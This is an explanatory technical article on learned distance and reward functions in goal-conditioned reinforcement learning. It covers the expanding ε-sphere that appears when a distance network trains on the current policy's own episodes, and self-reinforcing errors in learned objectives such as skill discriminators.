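# Training a learned distance or reward on the current policy's own data: the expanding ε-sphere and self-reinforcing errors

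## Goal-reaching agents and the distances they learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a high total reward. In the textbook case, a person writes the reward rule in advance, and the rule stays the same while the agent improves. Some agents instead learn part of the rule during training. A neural network, called a learned objective, estimates how far the agent is from its goal or how good its behaviour was, and training alternates between updating the agent and updating this network. If the network learns only from situations that the agent's current behaviour produces, every change in behaviour also changes the network's training data, and therefore how the agent's next attempts are judged.

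The clearest documented case comes from Venkattaramanujam, Doan and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated robots to travel to many different places. As the robots got better at travelling, the region that counted as "goal reached" grew, an effect they named the "expanding ε-sphere". Their 2020 revision of the paper defines distance differently from the 2019 version. Understanding the case requires knowing how such an agent earns its reward and how a network can learn a distance that nobody has written down.

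### States, policies and the threshold reward

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment. One of the simulated robots is a ball that rolls around a room shaped like a figure eight, and its state is four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. Another, the ant, has four legs and a state of 41 numbers, including the torso's position and the joint angles. At each step the agent reads the state and picks an action, and the environment produces the next state. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it usually gives probabilities over actions rather than a single choice. An episode is one attempt, from a start state to a stopping point or a step limit, and its sequence of states and actions is a trajectory.

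A goal-conditioned policy takes a target state as an extra input and tries to reach it, so one network can handle many goals, whereas an ordinary policy handles one task. The goal may be a complete state or only part of one, such as the x and y coordinates of the ant's body. In the work of Venkattaramanujam and colleagues, every episode begins from the same start state, and the agent has no list of possible goals, so it has to discover them by moving around.

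The reward follows a very simple rule. Write d(s, g) for the distance from the current state s to the goal g, and ε for a threshold that the experimenter picks:

reward = 0 as long as d(s, g) ≥ ε

reward = 1, and the episode ends, as soon as d(s, g) < ε

The states that pass this test form the ε-sphere around the goal, though its shape depends on d and need not be round. The set-up goes back to *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017), which pointed out that the agent's average total reward for a goal equals its probability of reaching that goal within the time limit, because an episode's total reward is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 otherwise. The rule also requires little knowledge of the task, because in many real tasks it is easy to tell when an agent has reached the goal, even if it is hard to tell whether it is making progress.

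Some tolerance is unavoidable when positions and speeds are continuous. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) notes that with any randomness in the policy or the environment, the probability of landing exactly on the goal state is zero. *ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) still counts a goal as reached once the relevant part of the state, such as the position, is within ε of it.

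The distance d and the threshold ε together define success. With straight-line distance, Venkattaramanujam and colleagues set ε to 1 in the ant environments and 0.3 for the ball. With the learned distance, which is measured in steps, they set it to 60 in the ant environments and 20 for the ball. They chose these values after trying 50, 60 and 80 in the ant maze and 20 and 30 for the ball, using a distance network trained on random movements. They did not tune ε again for the network trained on the current policy's own movements, which is the version in which the problem appears.

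### Why straight-line distance misleads

Suppose an agent and its goal are on opposite sides of a thin wall between the two arms of a U-shaped corridor. They are half a metre apart in a straight line, but the agent has to walk ten metres round the bend to reach the goal. If ε is one metre and d is straight-line distance, the agent collects its reward without moving. A smaller ε prevents that mistake, but it doesn't help if the experimenter uses the distance itself as a continuous reward, with more reward for being closer. The agent then walks up to the wall and stays there, because every step towards the bend lowers its reward. Bohlinger and Peters argue for measuring distance in time because physical distance easily leads an agent into such dead ends in mazes, whereas travel time accounts for obstacles and what the agent can do.

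A popular alternative was to train a network to compress and reconstruct each state, then measure distance between the compressed versions. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues objected that this distance captures only resemblance, and two states that look alike can still be many actions apart.

Distances measured in steps account for walls. In *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict such distances for a point robot in an S-shaped maze, and its predicted distances to the goal closely matched the true ones. But their episodes started from positions all over the maze, so the network had data from everywhere. An agent that always starts from the same place has to explore the maze to collect such data.

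### First-passage time and commute time

The mathematics of counting steps comes from the study of random walks, in which a walker in state i moves to state k with a fixed, known probability P(i, k). The average first-passage time from A to B, written m(A→B) here, is the average number of steps a walker starting at A takes to first reach B. *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the average commute time as the average number of steps the walker takes to go from A to B and then back to A.

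commute time(A, B) = m(A→B) + m(B→A)

First-passage times obey a recursion, which the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives by looking at the first step. Either the walker gets to B straight away, or it gets to some other state k and still has m(k→B) to go:

m(A→B) = 1 + the sum, over all states k other than B, of P(A, k) × m(k→B)

A walker moves among three cells in a row, A, B and C. From A it always steps to B, so m(A→C) = 1 + m(B→C). From B it steps to A or C with equal probability, so m(B→C) = 1 + ½ m(A→C). Solving these equations gives m(A→C) = 4 and m(B→C) = 3. From C it always steps to B, so by symmetry the trip from C to A also takes 4 steps on average. The commute time between A and C is therefore 8, and half of it is 4.

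The average number of steps can differ between the two directions. Going from A to B takes exactly 1 step, while going from B to A takes 3 on average, because the walker may go to C first. The commute time is the sum of the two, 4 steps here. *Mathematics of Data Science* shows that it is a metric: it is zero only between a state and itself, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third state never makes it shorter (the triangle inequality).

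All of these numbers depend on how the walker moves. In the same corridor, an agent that always heads for its destination gets from A to C in 2 steps, while the aimless walker took 4.

### The action distance

The action distance is a step count of this kind, with the agent's own policy as the rule of movement. In the 2019 version, Venkattaramanujam and colleagues describe it as a one-way average, the expected number of actions that the policy π needs to get from one state to the other. The formula they give for it is

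d(A, B) = average of | t(A) − t(B) |

where t(A) and t(B) are the steps at which A and B occur in a trajectory, and the average runs over trajectories of π that contain both. For a goal-conditioned policy it also runs over the goals that the agent was pursuing. The bars make the difference positive, so in practice the formula pools trips from A to B with trips from B to A. The 2019 text adds that this is a distance only in a loose sense. If the agent can pass through the same state twice, for example, the distance from that state to itself is not zero.

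The 2020 version starts from first-passage times and takes half the commute time:

d(A, B) = ½ [ m(A→B) + m(B→A) ]

This gives a cleaner object, but real data do not supply the two directions in equal amounts. A policy produces more trips out of states that it visits often. The revision therefore weights each direction by ρ, the share of time that the policy spends in the state where the trip begins. With those weights the distance that fits best is

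[ ρ(A) m(A→B) + ρ(B) m(B→A) ] / [ ρ(A) + ρ(B) ]

which equals half the commute time only when the policy visits A and B equally often. In the three-cell corridor the walker spends a quarter of its time in A and half in B, and the weighted distance between them comes to 2⅓ where half the commute time is 2.

The revision's link to the theory of random walks on graphs also assumes, as its appendix states explicitly, that movement under the policy is reversible, meaning that in the long run the agent goes from A to B as often as from B to A. This is reasonable for aimless wandering over flat ground, but less so for an agent that has learned to head from a fixed start towards its goals, which is the kind of agent the distance is eventually meant for.

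### Fitting a network to the distance

Nobody can compute these averages exactly for a robot with 41 state variables, and the reward rule needs a distance at every step. So Venkattaramanujam and colleagues train a network e that turns each state into a list of numbers, an embedding, and they adjust the network until the distance between two embeddings matches the action distance between the two states. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the squared mismatch:

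( ‖ e(A) − e(B) ‖ − d(A, B) )²

Statisticians call this idea metric multidimensional scaling, and it resembles redrawing a map from a table of road distances between towns. The double bars denote a standard measure of length. The experiments use the 1-norm, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. The 2020 version also raises the length to a power q. According to its appendix, a larger q gives more weight to long distances, widens the region that the network places near a given state, and makes near and far states harder to tell apart.

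Whatever the power, such a length is the same in both directions, so the network cannot represent a hill that is harder to climb than to slide down. *Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue for asymmetric distances. Half the commute time at least suits such a network, because it is already an average of the two directions.

The targets for the loss come from trajectories. If state A occurs at step 12 of an episode and state B at step 40, the pair (A, B) gets the target 28. A single count may be far from typical, but the squared loss pulls the prediction towards the mean training count for similar pairs. The 2020 version counts from the first occurrence of a state. It treats two states as the same when they differ by less than 0.0001, because a robot rarely returns to exactly the same joint angles. The title calls the method self-supervised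 because no human labels the data. The method is still in use. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) describes training a network to predict the number of steps between two states of one imagined trajectory and using the negative of that prediction as the agent's reward.

The distance network is small, with one hidden layer of 64 units and an embedding of 20 numbers. The agent needs a distance that makes some sense before it can learn, because the distance determines when an episode ends. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues therefore start by collecting 100,000 samples with a randomly initialized policy network and training the distance network on them for 50 passes. Then, after every policy update, they train the distance network for one pass over new data, in batches of 32 and with a low learning rate of 0.00001. The next episodes use the updated distance,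 but ε keeps its original value.

### What the targets leave out

A pair of states yields a target only if both occur in the same episode, and this skews the result in two ways.

One source of error is the length of episodes. Suppose the trip from A to B takes 50 steps half the time and 400 steps the other half, for a true average of 225. If episodes last 200 steps, the long trips never finish and produce no targets, so the network learns 50. Hartikainen and colleagues acknowledge this effect for their own distance, which they fit in nearly the same way. A trajectory of T steps that passes through the first state at step i cannot record a trip longer than T − i steps, so the estimate is biased towards zero. They did not find this a major limitation in practice, since the bias is smaller for short distances. It should therefore matter less for testing arrival, which only requires accuracy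 near ε, than for estimating long distances.

The other has to do with failure, and Hartikainen and colleagues illustrate it with a small example. An agent can reach its goal by two routes. The risky route has one intermediate state, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise falls into a trap it can never leave. The safe route has two intermediate states and always succeeds. Suppose p is 0.1 and the agent tries each route 100 times. On the safe route it arrives all 100 times, in 3 steps. On the risky route it arrives 10 times, in 2 steps, and the other 90 episodes end in the trap. Those 90 episodes never reach the goal, so they don't count toward the average number of steps. The learned distance by the risky route is therefore 2, and it would still be 2 if p were one in a million. An agent that follows the shortest learned distance takes the risky route every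 time.

Bohlinger and Peters (2026) quantify the same flaw by comparing two actions. Each reaches the goal after exactly 200 steps when it succeeds, but one succeeds in 90% of attempts and the other in 10%. A distance learned only from the successes is the same for both. When failures are included, with a horizon of 1,000 steps and later steps slightly discounted, the expected wait is about 226 steps for the first action and about 587 for the second. Their method treats unreached goals as censored data, meaning durations for which only a lower bound is known. More generally, Akella and colleagues (2023) observe in *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that methods that minimise the number of steps to a goal rely on the tacit assumption that the agent always reaches it.

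The flaw affects the threshold reward differently, because that reward uses the distance only to decide whether the agent has arrived, not to choose a route. A state can lie inside the ε-sphere even if the agent seldom reaches the goal from it, as long as the agent gets there quickly when it succeeds. For example, the agent can earn the full reward for standing at the edge of a gap that it would usually fail to cross.

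Counting only successes also breaks the triangle inequality. For example, an agent at A might nearly always walk a ten-step corridor to C, but once in a hundred episodes go through a side door to B and then to C, one step each. The learned distance is 1 from A to B and 1 from B to C, but almost 10 from A to C. Hartikainen and colleagues accept in a footnote that their distances are not true metrics. If no episode connects two states, the data don't constrain the distance between them. Bohlinger and Peters warn that a network can then put unrelated states close together, and add a separate penalty to push such pairs apart.

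### Whose steps the distance counts

The number of steps to a goal depends on the policy, and Myers, Zheng, Eysenbach and Levine (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, ask whether such a distance refers to the agent's current policy or to the best possible one. A distance for the best policy is available in principle. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, give the agent a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal. The value of a state, meaning the total reward the best policy can expect from there, is then the negative of the shortest path's length. That target depends on the environment and the test for arrival, and it does not change as the agent improves.

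It is also harder to learn. Hartikainen and colleagues replaced their step-count regression with an update rule of that family on a simulated robot hand that had to turn a valve. The agent failed to learn the task from either camera images or a compact description of the state, while plain regression on observed step counts worked in both cases. However, the regression estimates how many steps the policy that produced the data takes, so its distances depend on that policy.

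The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" need some care here, because in reinforcement learning they normally describe how the policy learns. An on-policy algorithm improves the policy using only episodes from its latest version, and an off-policy algorithm can also reuse old ones. A learned objective raises the same question separately. On-policy training of the objective means fitting it only to states that the current policy produces. Off-policy training of the objective means fitting it to states from some other behaviour, such as random actions or older policies. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues stress that the two choices are independent, and the experiments bear them out:

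| Set-up | Data for the policy | Data for the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Venkattaramanujam and colleagues, on-policy distance | Episodes of the current policy | The same episodes |
| Venkattaramanujam and colleagues, off-policy distance | Episodes of the current policy | Random actions at the end of those episodes |
| Hartikainen and colleagues | A store of old and new episodes | The most recent 10,000 to 100,000 steps |

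The last row combines an off-policy learner for the policy with an objective that has to keep up with the current policy. "Current" is a matter of degree here, because the experimenters varied the size of the recent pool from task to task. For the simulated ant, the pool held 10,000 steps, or ten full-length episodes.

The middle row depends on the policy more than its label suggests. The random actions follow a fixed rule, so the number of steps they take between two given states does not shrink as the agent gains skill. But they start where the agent's episode has just ended, so the states the network learns about still change with the policy.

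A learned distance is one kind of learned objective. Another is a reward model, a network that scores a piece of behaviour, usually after training on human judgements about which of two pieces is better. A third is a success classifier, which is trained on examples of the desired outcome and gives the probability that a state counts as success. Hartikainen and colleagues compared their distance method with a method of each other kind. On simulated walking tasks, it did better on all but one than a reward-model method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. The distance method used 100 choices of a preferred state, which a program made in place of a person, and the reward-model method used 750 comparisons between pairs of sequences. On a real robot hand turning a valve, the distance method used ten human choices and reached similar results to VICE, a classifier method that started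 from 20 pictures of the finished job. In all of these methods, a modest amount of human input has to guide everything the agent does, and the designer again has to decide whose behaviour supplies the training data.

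## How the region that counts as the goal grows: the expanding ε-sphere

When a distance network learns from the current policy's own episodes, the test for reaching the goal depends on how fast the agent travels. As the agent gets faster, it takes fewer steps between the same two states, so the network predicts shorter distances and the same ε covers a larger region around the goal. A skilled agent can then collect the full reward at a spot that would have counted as too far away when it was a beginner.

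### From a better policy to a larger region

The argument starts from the premise that training teaches the agent to reach its goals in fewer steps. The threshold reward alone doesn't guarantee this, because the agent receives a reward of 1 whether it succeeds after 20 steps or 200. The discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, gives the agent a reason to take shorter routes. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues set it to 0.99 per step, so a reward 20 steps away is worth about 0.82 to the agent and a reward 60 steps away about 0.55.

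The on-policy distance network trains on the same episodes. Suppose the ant needs 100 steps to get from the mouth of a corridor to the bend early in training, and 50 steps later on. The targets for that pair of places fall from 100 to 50, and the network's prediction falls too over the next rounds of training. The threshold in the ant environments stays at 60, so the mouth of the corridor is at first outside the ε-sphere around the bend and later inside it.

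Each episode also ends when the agent enters the sphere. An agent pursuing a goal g therefore learns a short path to the sphere's boundary but, under that goal, never practices going from the boundary to g. As the sphere grows, so does the region where the agent doesn't get this practice. In *Automatic Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning using Learned Distances and Automatic Curriculum Generation*, a master's thesis on the same work, Venkattaramanujam (2020) concludes that the sphere should stay as small as possible. With an on-policy distance, this would mean lowering ε as the agent gets better at reaching g.

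This account doesn't explain where the step counts for trips ending at g come from. If episodes aimed at g stop before reaching it, the counts have to come from episodes with other goals. The action distance averages over all the goals the agent was pursuing, and an agent heading for the far end of a corridor passes many nearer places at full speed. So the learned distance to a nearer place falls largely because the agent passes it quickly on the way to other goals. The published argument doesn't state this, but it follows from the set-up. It suggests that the effect should be stronger for places on the way to somewhere else than for the last corner of a dead end, because few episodes pass through such a corner and the network has to estimate the distances to it from similar pairs of states.

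It also means that the learned distance inside the sphere may reflect a skill that the agent lacks when g is its goal. Suppose the distance network has learned, from trips that continued beyond g, that getting from the boundary to g takes 59 steps. When g itself was the goal, the agent always stopped at the boundary, so whether it could finish the trip depends on how well the policy network generalizes from one goal to nearby goals.

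### A worked example on a line

A long row of cells makes the growth easy to calculate. At every step the agent moves one cell towards its destination with probability p, and one cell away from it with probability 1 − p. A beginner has a p slightly above one half, and training raises it towards 1. On average each step brings the agent closer by

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 cells

so covering n cells takes n / (2p − 1) steps on average. The recursion for first-passage times confirms this. Writing m(n) for the average time from n cells away,

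m(n) = 1 + p × m(n − 1) + (1 − p) × m(n + 1)

and n / (2p − 1) solves it, with m(0) = 0. Since the agent travels equally well in both directions, half the commute time comes to the same number, and the example works for both versions of the action distance.

With ε = 20, a cell counts as the goal when n / (2p − 1) is below 20, or equivalently when n is below 20 × (2p − 1).

| Probability p of stepping towards the destination | Average steps per cell | Farthest cell that counts as the goal |
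|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 15 |
| 1 | 1 | 19 |

The region reaches 3 cells from the goal at first and 19 at the end. On an open floor, where it spreads in every direction, its area would grow with the square of that reach, by (19/3)² or about fortyfold. Counting only whole cells inflates this figure. The exact boundary moves from 4 to 20 cells, so the reach grows fivefold and the area would grow twenty-five-fold.

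A smaller ε makes the region smaller at every stage of training, which may be enough in practice, but the region still grows by the same factor. The boundary lies at ε × (2p − 1), so ε cancels in the ratio of final to initial reach, and the ratio depends only on the agent's speed. The agent covers a cell in five steps at the start and in one step at the end, so the boundary ends up five times as far out whether ε is 20 or 60.

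If the start state is 10 cells from the goal, the agent has to cover 7 cells to get its reward at p = 0.6, but only one at p = 0.75. Once p passes 0.75, the start state lies inside the sphere, and the episode ends in success before the agent moves.

That would also affect which goals the agent practises. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues used a curriculum, a procedure that adjusts the difficulty of the goals during training, from *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. This curriculum keeps goals that the agent reaches with a probability between a lower and an upper limit. A goal whose sphere contains the start state has a success rate of 100%, so the curriculum would drop it as too easy, even if the agent has never been closer than 10 cells to it.

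### An accurate distance that keeps changing

The line example contains no estimation error. At p = 0.6 the agent does need 15 steps to cover 3 cells, and at p = 1 it does need 19 steps to cover 19. The distance can be accurate for the current policy throughout training while the region it defines keeps growing, just as the area within twenty minutes of a railway station is larger for a cyclist than for a pedestrian.

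Whether this growth is a fault depends on what ε is supposed to mean. If "goal reached" means that the agent could get there within 20 steps, the region should grow, because a better agent can get there from further away. If it means that the agent is in a particular place, such as a robot standing at a charging point, the test becomes more lenient as the agent improves.

Venkattaramanujam and colleagues describe the underlying problem as non-stationarity, meaning that the quantity the network has to learn changes during training. The data shift because the policy changes and because the curriculum changes the goals it pursues. More data or a larger network would not help, since the network would only follow the policy more closely. A network that learns slowly would delay the growth of the ε-sphere, because its distances would still reflect the slower agent of some updates ago.

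This makes the expanding sphere different from a loop in which wrong predictions produce data that make the predictions worse, though a learned distance can suffer from that too. Venkattaramanujam notes that a distance network may generalise badly and mark an impossible goal as achieved, and that a goal generator trained on such successes then proposes more impossible goals.

### Where the growth stops

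Venkattaramanujam and colleagues say that the region grows only until the agent has learned an optimal policy for the goal. The shortest possible trip from s to g, under any policy, takes h(s, g) steps. In a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, every recorded trip from s to g takes at least h(s, g) steps, so the average is also at least h(s, g). If the average is below ε, then h(s, g) is below ε too. The sphere therefore always stays inside the region that shortest-path distance would give, which on the line ends at cell 19.

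With shortest-path distance, the region has the same maximum size, but it is that large from the start of training. Myers and colleagues point out that in deterministic environments, several seemingly different definitions of the distance to a goal all reduce to the minimum travel time. An agent that used this distance with ε = 20 would immediately count all 19 cells as the goal, while it can still barely walk. The region would be larger than the on-policy one for almost all of training, but it would not change, so an experimenter could choose a suitable ε once.

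Failed trips yield no targets, but this doesn't affect the ceiling either, because every remaining target in the average is still at least h(s, g).

The direction of travel matters because the training data pool both directions. Suppose an agent can slide down a hill in 10 steps but needs at least 100 to climb it. If nearly all its episodes go downhill, the pooled average is close to 10. With ε = 20, an agent at the bottom then counts as having reached the summit, although no policy could get there in fewer than 100 steps. With pooled data, the easier direction sets the ceiling. If the data held equal numbers of trips in both directions, the average would be half the commute time, which is at least 55 here, and the bottom of the hill would stay outside the ε-sphere.

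The ceiling also applies only to the targets. A neural network's prediction for a pair of states can fall below every step count in its training data for similar pairs, and the argument does not limit how far.

### Chance and failed attempts

If an action's outcome depends on chance, a route may have no fixed length, so the shortest path needs a new definition. A natural choice is the lowest average number of steps any policy can achieve, counting every attempt, including those that never reach the goal. A distance learned only from successful trips can be lower than this average, as it is for the risky route in Hartikainen and colleagues' example.

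The same thing can put a state inside the ε-sphere when the ceiling should keep it out. Suppose an agent can reach its goal in 10 steps along an icy ledge, but falls into a pit nine times out of ten, while a safe road around the mountain takes 40 steps. Counting every attempt, the best average is 40, so with ε = 20 the start should lie outside the sphere. But if the agent always tries the ledge, its targets are all 10, because failed attempts produce none, and the start lies well inside.

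Even then, the sphere has a limit, though a looser one. If the average over successful trips is below ε, at least one of those trips took fewer than ε steps. The sphere can therefore contain only states from which the agent could, with enough luck, reach the goal in fewer than ε steps. This amounts to measuring shortest-path distance as if every possible move were certain, so the sphere can include states from which the agent would succeed only once in a million attempts.

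The distance is often defined only over successful trips. *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) defines it as the expected number of steps between two states, given that the agent visited both in the same episode. It sorts distances into bins and trains a network to predict the right bin, which is easier than predicting a number. Binning still leaves out failed trips. *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* shows that predicting a bin and averaging over the bins is equivalent in the limit to fitting the average step count. The bin probabilities add up to 1, which leaves no probability for never arriving.

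Failed attempts can even make the region shrink. Suppose the agent on the mountain gives up the ledge and learns to take the road, so that its success rate rises from 10% to 100% and its learned distance rises from 10 to 40. The start now lies outside the sphere, so the region has shrunk because the policy got better. A time limit can also shrink the region, even without pits. An early policy may finish only its quickest trips within the limit, while a better one also finishes the slow trips, which adds larger counts to the average. The first premise of the argument therefore has to be about speed, because the ε-sphere may stay the same or shrink if the agent mainly becomes more reliable.

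Early in training, more trips could succeed while the successful ones also get shorter. Reasoning alone doesn't settle which effect is larger for a particular robot.

### The heatmaps from the ant maze

The direct evidence for the expansion is a set of heatmaps from the U-shaped ant maze, with goals given as x and y coordinates. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues fixed one reference location near the start and coloured the rest of the maze by its predicted distance to that location, with darker colours for smaller distances. The thesis labels the maps by training iteration (10, 20, 50, 75, 100, 120, 150 and 200). One row shows the on-policy distance, and the other shows the off-policy distance, which was learned from random actions.

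In the on-policy row, places far from the reference location in straight-line distance get darker as training goes on. The 2019 text points out a thin dark patch whose orientation matches the best route to the places around the corner. In the other row, the dark region grows much less and stays concentrated around the reference location almost throughout training.

This is what the argument predicts. The shape of the patch is particularly helpful evidence, because a general drift towards smaller predictions, caused for instance by the network's training settings, would not be expected to follow the agent's route. But the maps show colours, and neither the 2019 text nor the thesis gives the area within 60 steps of the reference location, so readers can see that the region grew but not by how much. The choice of location probably also makes the effect more visible. All episodes begin nearby,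 so trips to many different goals pass close to it, and the learned distance to it should fall more than the distance to most other places.

It's also unclear how many training runs the maps represent. The thesis states that all plots show the mean and a 95% confidence interval over five random seeds, meaning five training runs with different random numbers. This fits the learning curves, but the heatmaps show no interval, and the text doesn't say whether they average five runs or come from one.

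The two rows differ in more than the skill of the policy that produced the data. The random actions last for a fixed number of steps, so they can't cover a trip longer than that, while a full episode can connect the start with the far end of the maze. The random actions also begin where successful episodes end. As the curriculum moves on to more distant goals, fewer of them start near the reference location, so the network may receive little new data about that location. Some of the stability in the off-policy row could come from this. The thesis doesn't report a test that separates these effects, such as saving the policy at several points in training, letting each saved version travel between the same places, and fitting a new distance network to each set of trips.

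The threshold favoured the random data too, because the experimenters had tuned ε only for the off-policy distance. On the line, a walker that steps left or right with equal probability needs n² steps on average to first get n cells away in either direction, so in 60 steps it typically gets about 7 cells away. A walker that always steps the same way covers 59 cells in fewer than 60 steps. A threshold of 60 could therefore cover a compact neighbourhood when movement is random but a large part of a maze when the agent is skilled. The ant's movement is much more complicated, but it should also get further when it moves with a purpose. A lower threshold for the on-policy distance might have kept its sphere acceptably small even at the end of training.

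### Coverage in the maze

The heatmaps don't show whether the growth did any harm, but we can check using coverage, the probability of reaching a goal averaged over all goals in the environment. To measure it, Venkattaramanujam and colleagues divided the floor into a fine grid, placed a goal at the centre of each cell, and let the agent attempt each goal a few times. They counted a goal as reached when the agent came close enough in straight-line distance (within 1 unit for the ant), so the measurement doesn't use the learned distance.

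With x and y coordinates as goals, the agents trained with a learned distance achieved about the same coverage as agents trained with straight-line distance. The first version of the paper, which Venkattaramanujam and colleagues submitted on 5 July 2019, says that the learned on-policy distance did at least as well as the learned off-policy one in all experiments, and often significantly better. But the thesis, dated 23 June 2020, says that the two performed similarly.

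The 2019 version recommends training on random actions because it is simpler and easier to use, not because it gives better results. It explains that a growing sphere makes ε hard to set, most of all when the final agent has to be evaluated with the learned distance because nothing like straight-line distance is available. Straight-line distance was available in the ant maze, so ε would be harder to set for a designer who turns to a learned distance because there is no good alternative.

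The coverage results also count against the most worrying version of the argument, in which the ant learns only to walk to a distant boundary and can't get from there to the goal. Such an ant would often have stopped more than 1 unit short of the goal, which would have lowered its coverage. The policy network may have applied what it learned from neighbouring goals to the last stretch, or the sphere may have become large only around goals that the ant had already mastered, or may not have grown enough to matter. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Logging the ant's straight-line distance from the goal at the end of each training episode would have helped, because that distance should rise during training if the sphere expands as the argument describes.

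### Goals that include the whole state

Venkattaramanujam and colleagues also trained agents whose goals were complete states. The agent controlling the ball had to reach a given position with a given velocity, and it learned more slowly than with positions alone. The ant's state consists of 41 numbers, and reaching every combination of them would have been infeasible, so they kept the position from each candidate goal and replaced everything else with a stable standing pose. The distance network still trained on the states that the ant passed through.

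Venkattaramanujam reports that the expansion did not appear in the heatmaps for full-state goals, "possibly due to the stabilization of the ant during evaluation". This is plausible because a walking ant rarely passes through the standing pose, so its episodes contain few trips that end in a state like the goal. As the ant learns to walk faster, the step counts between its walking poses fall, but the data contain little evidence that the standing pose has also become closer. If this explanation is right, the expansion depends on the agent passing through its goals on the way to other places, which happens often when a goal is a point on the floor.

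The thesis does not test this explanation. One test would be to choose reference states from the middle of the ant's stride and check whether the dark region grows around them. The thesis also includes heatmaps made from camera images, but they can't test the explanation because the network learned from a fixed batch of episodes, with no policy improving during training.

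## When errors in a learned objective correct themselves and when they grow

The ε-sphere can grow even if every learned distance is accurate, because a skilled agent travels faster. But learned objectives also contain errors. When an objective is trained on the current policy's data, it shapes the policy, which shapes the data used to train the next version of the objective. An error anywhere in this loop can lead the agent to the data that would correct it, or persist by keeping the agent away from that data.

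The expansion that Venkattaramanujam and colleagues describe doesn't require the whole feedback loop, because the discount factor would make the agent faster even if the distance network never changed. The expansion would reinforce itself only if a larger sphere also led to shorter learned distances.

### Errors that attract the agent and errors that repel it

In a simple example, an agent can pull lever A, which pays 5, or lever B, which pays 6. It has a learned estimate of each payment and always pulls the lever with the higher estimate. After each pull, it sees the payment and adjusts that lever's estimate.

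If the estimates start at 8 for A and 6 for B, the agent pulls A and receives 5. The estimate for A falls with every pull until it drops below 6, and then the agent switches to B. If the estimates start at 5 for A and 3 for B, the agent pulls A forever. It never observes B's reward, so the estimate for B stays at 3. Occasional random pulls would correct that estimate.

*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) uses the term "corrective feedback" for the way an overestimate leads the agent to collect evidence against it. This requires an estimate that keeps learning, because an agent with a frozen reward model would keep pulling the overvalued lever. It also requires labels from outside the learner, such as the machine's actual payments.

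With the threshold reward, the learned distance also decides when an episode ends, and this changes which errors survive.

| Error in the learned objective | What the agent does | New data about the error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward too high in some state | Returns to that state | Plenty |
| Reward too low in some state | Avoids that state | Almost none |
| Distance to the goal too high | Keeps moving after it has arrived | Step counts for trips around the goal |
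| Distance to the goal too low | Collects its reward and stops short | None for the remaining stretch, except on trips to other goals |

A distance that is too low acts like a reward that is too high and attracts the agent to the edge of the sphere. But the episode ends there, so the agent never takes the steps that would show how far away the goal is. A distance that is too high is more likely to be corrected, because the agent keeps moving near the goal. The curriculum can prevent this correction by dropping goals that the agent never seems to reach, even one it has already stood on many times.

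### Skills that stay in the first room

Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, measured what happens when a learned reward is too low in unfamiliar places. Their agents had no task. At the start of each episode the program drew a skill number at random and gave it to the policy. A second network, the discriminator, then looked at the state where the episode ended and assigned a probability to each skill number. The policy's reward was

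reward = log q(z) − log p(z)

where z is the skill number that the program drew, q(z) is the discriminator's probability for it, and p(z) is the probability of drawing it. With 128 equally likely skills and logarithms to base 2, the agent earns 7 bits if the discriminator identifies the skill with certainty and 0 if it gives every skill the same probability. The agent therefore earns most when each skill leads to a different place.

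The discriminator has examples only from places the policy has visited. In a new place its predictions are poor, so the reward is low even if one skill could reach that place reliably and no other skill goes there. A few more visits would supply the missing examples, but the policy learns to stay away because the reward is low. Strouse and colleagues call this "pessimistic exploration". The program chose the skill number, so the labels are correct, and the error persists only because the agent doesn't collect enough labeled examples.

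They tested this in a grid of four rooms with 104 cells. The agent started in the top-left corner and had 20 steps, enough to reach all but one cell. Without help, agents learned at most 30 skills, measured as 2 to the power of the average reward in bits, and barely left the first room.

The remedy was to train several discriminators at once and pay the policy a bonus for states where they disagreed:

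bonus = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If one discriminator predicts skill 1 with certainty and another predicts skill 2 with certainty, each prediction has an entropy of 0, but their average is an even split with an entropy of 1, so the bonus is 1 bit. If both predict an even split because the two skills end in the same place, each prediction and their average have an entropy of 1, so the bonus is 0. The agent gets a bonus for reaching places the discriminators have not learned about yet, but not for skills that overlap.

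With the disagreement bonus, agents explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, around 90 in the best runs. The plotted skill counts cover the best 10 of 20 runs for each method, so a typical run may have done worse. A simple bonus for rarely visited cells worked about as well, which supports the diagnosis that the discriminator had too few visits to learn from. Training several discriminators without the disagreement bonus helped only slightly. The disagreement bonus also increased the number of skills across 57 Atari games, where a popular general-purpose novelty bonus gave no significant improvement.

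The bonus can run out before every skill has benefited. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) points out that once some skills reach a new area, the discriminators come to agree there, so skills still stuck elsewhere earn no bonus for going there. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) describes a "dead loop" at the start of training. The robot moves in much the same way whatever its skill number, so the discriminator can't tell the skills apart, and the reward gives the policy no information about how to make them differ.

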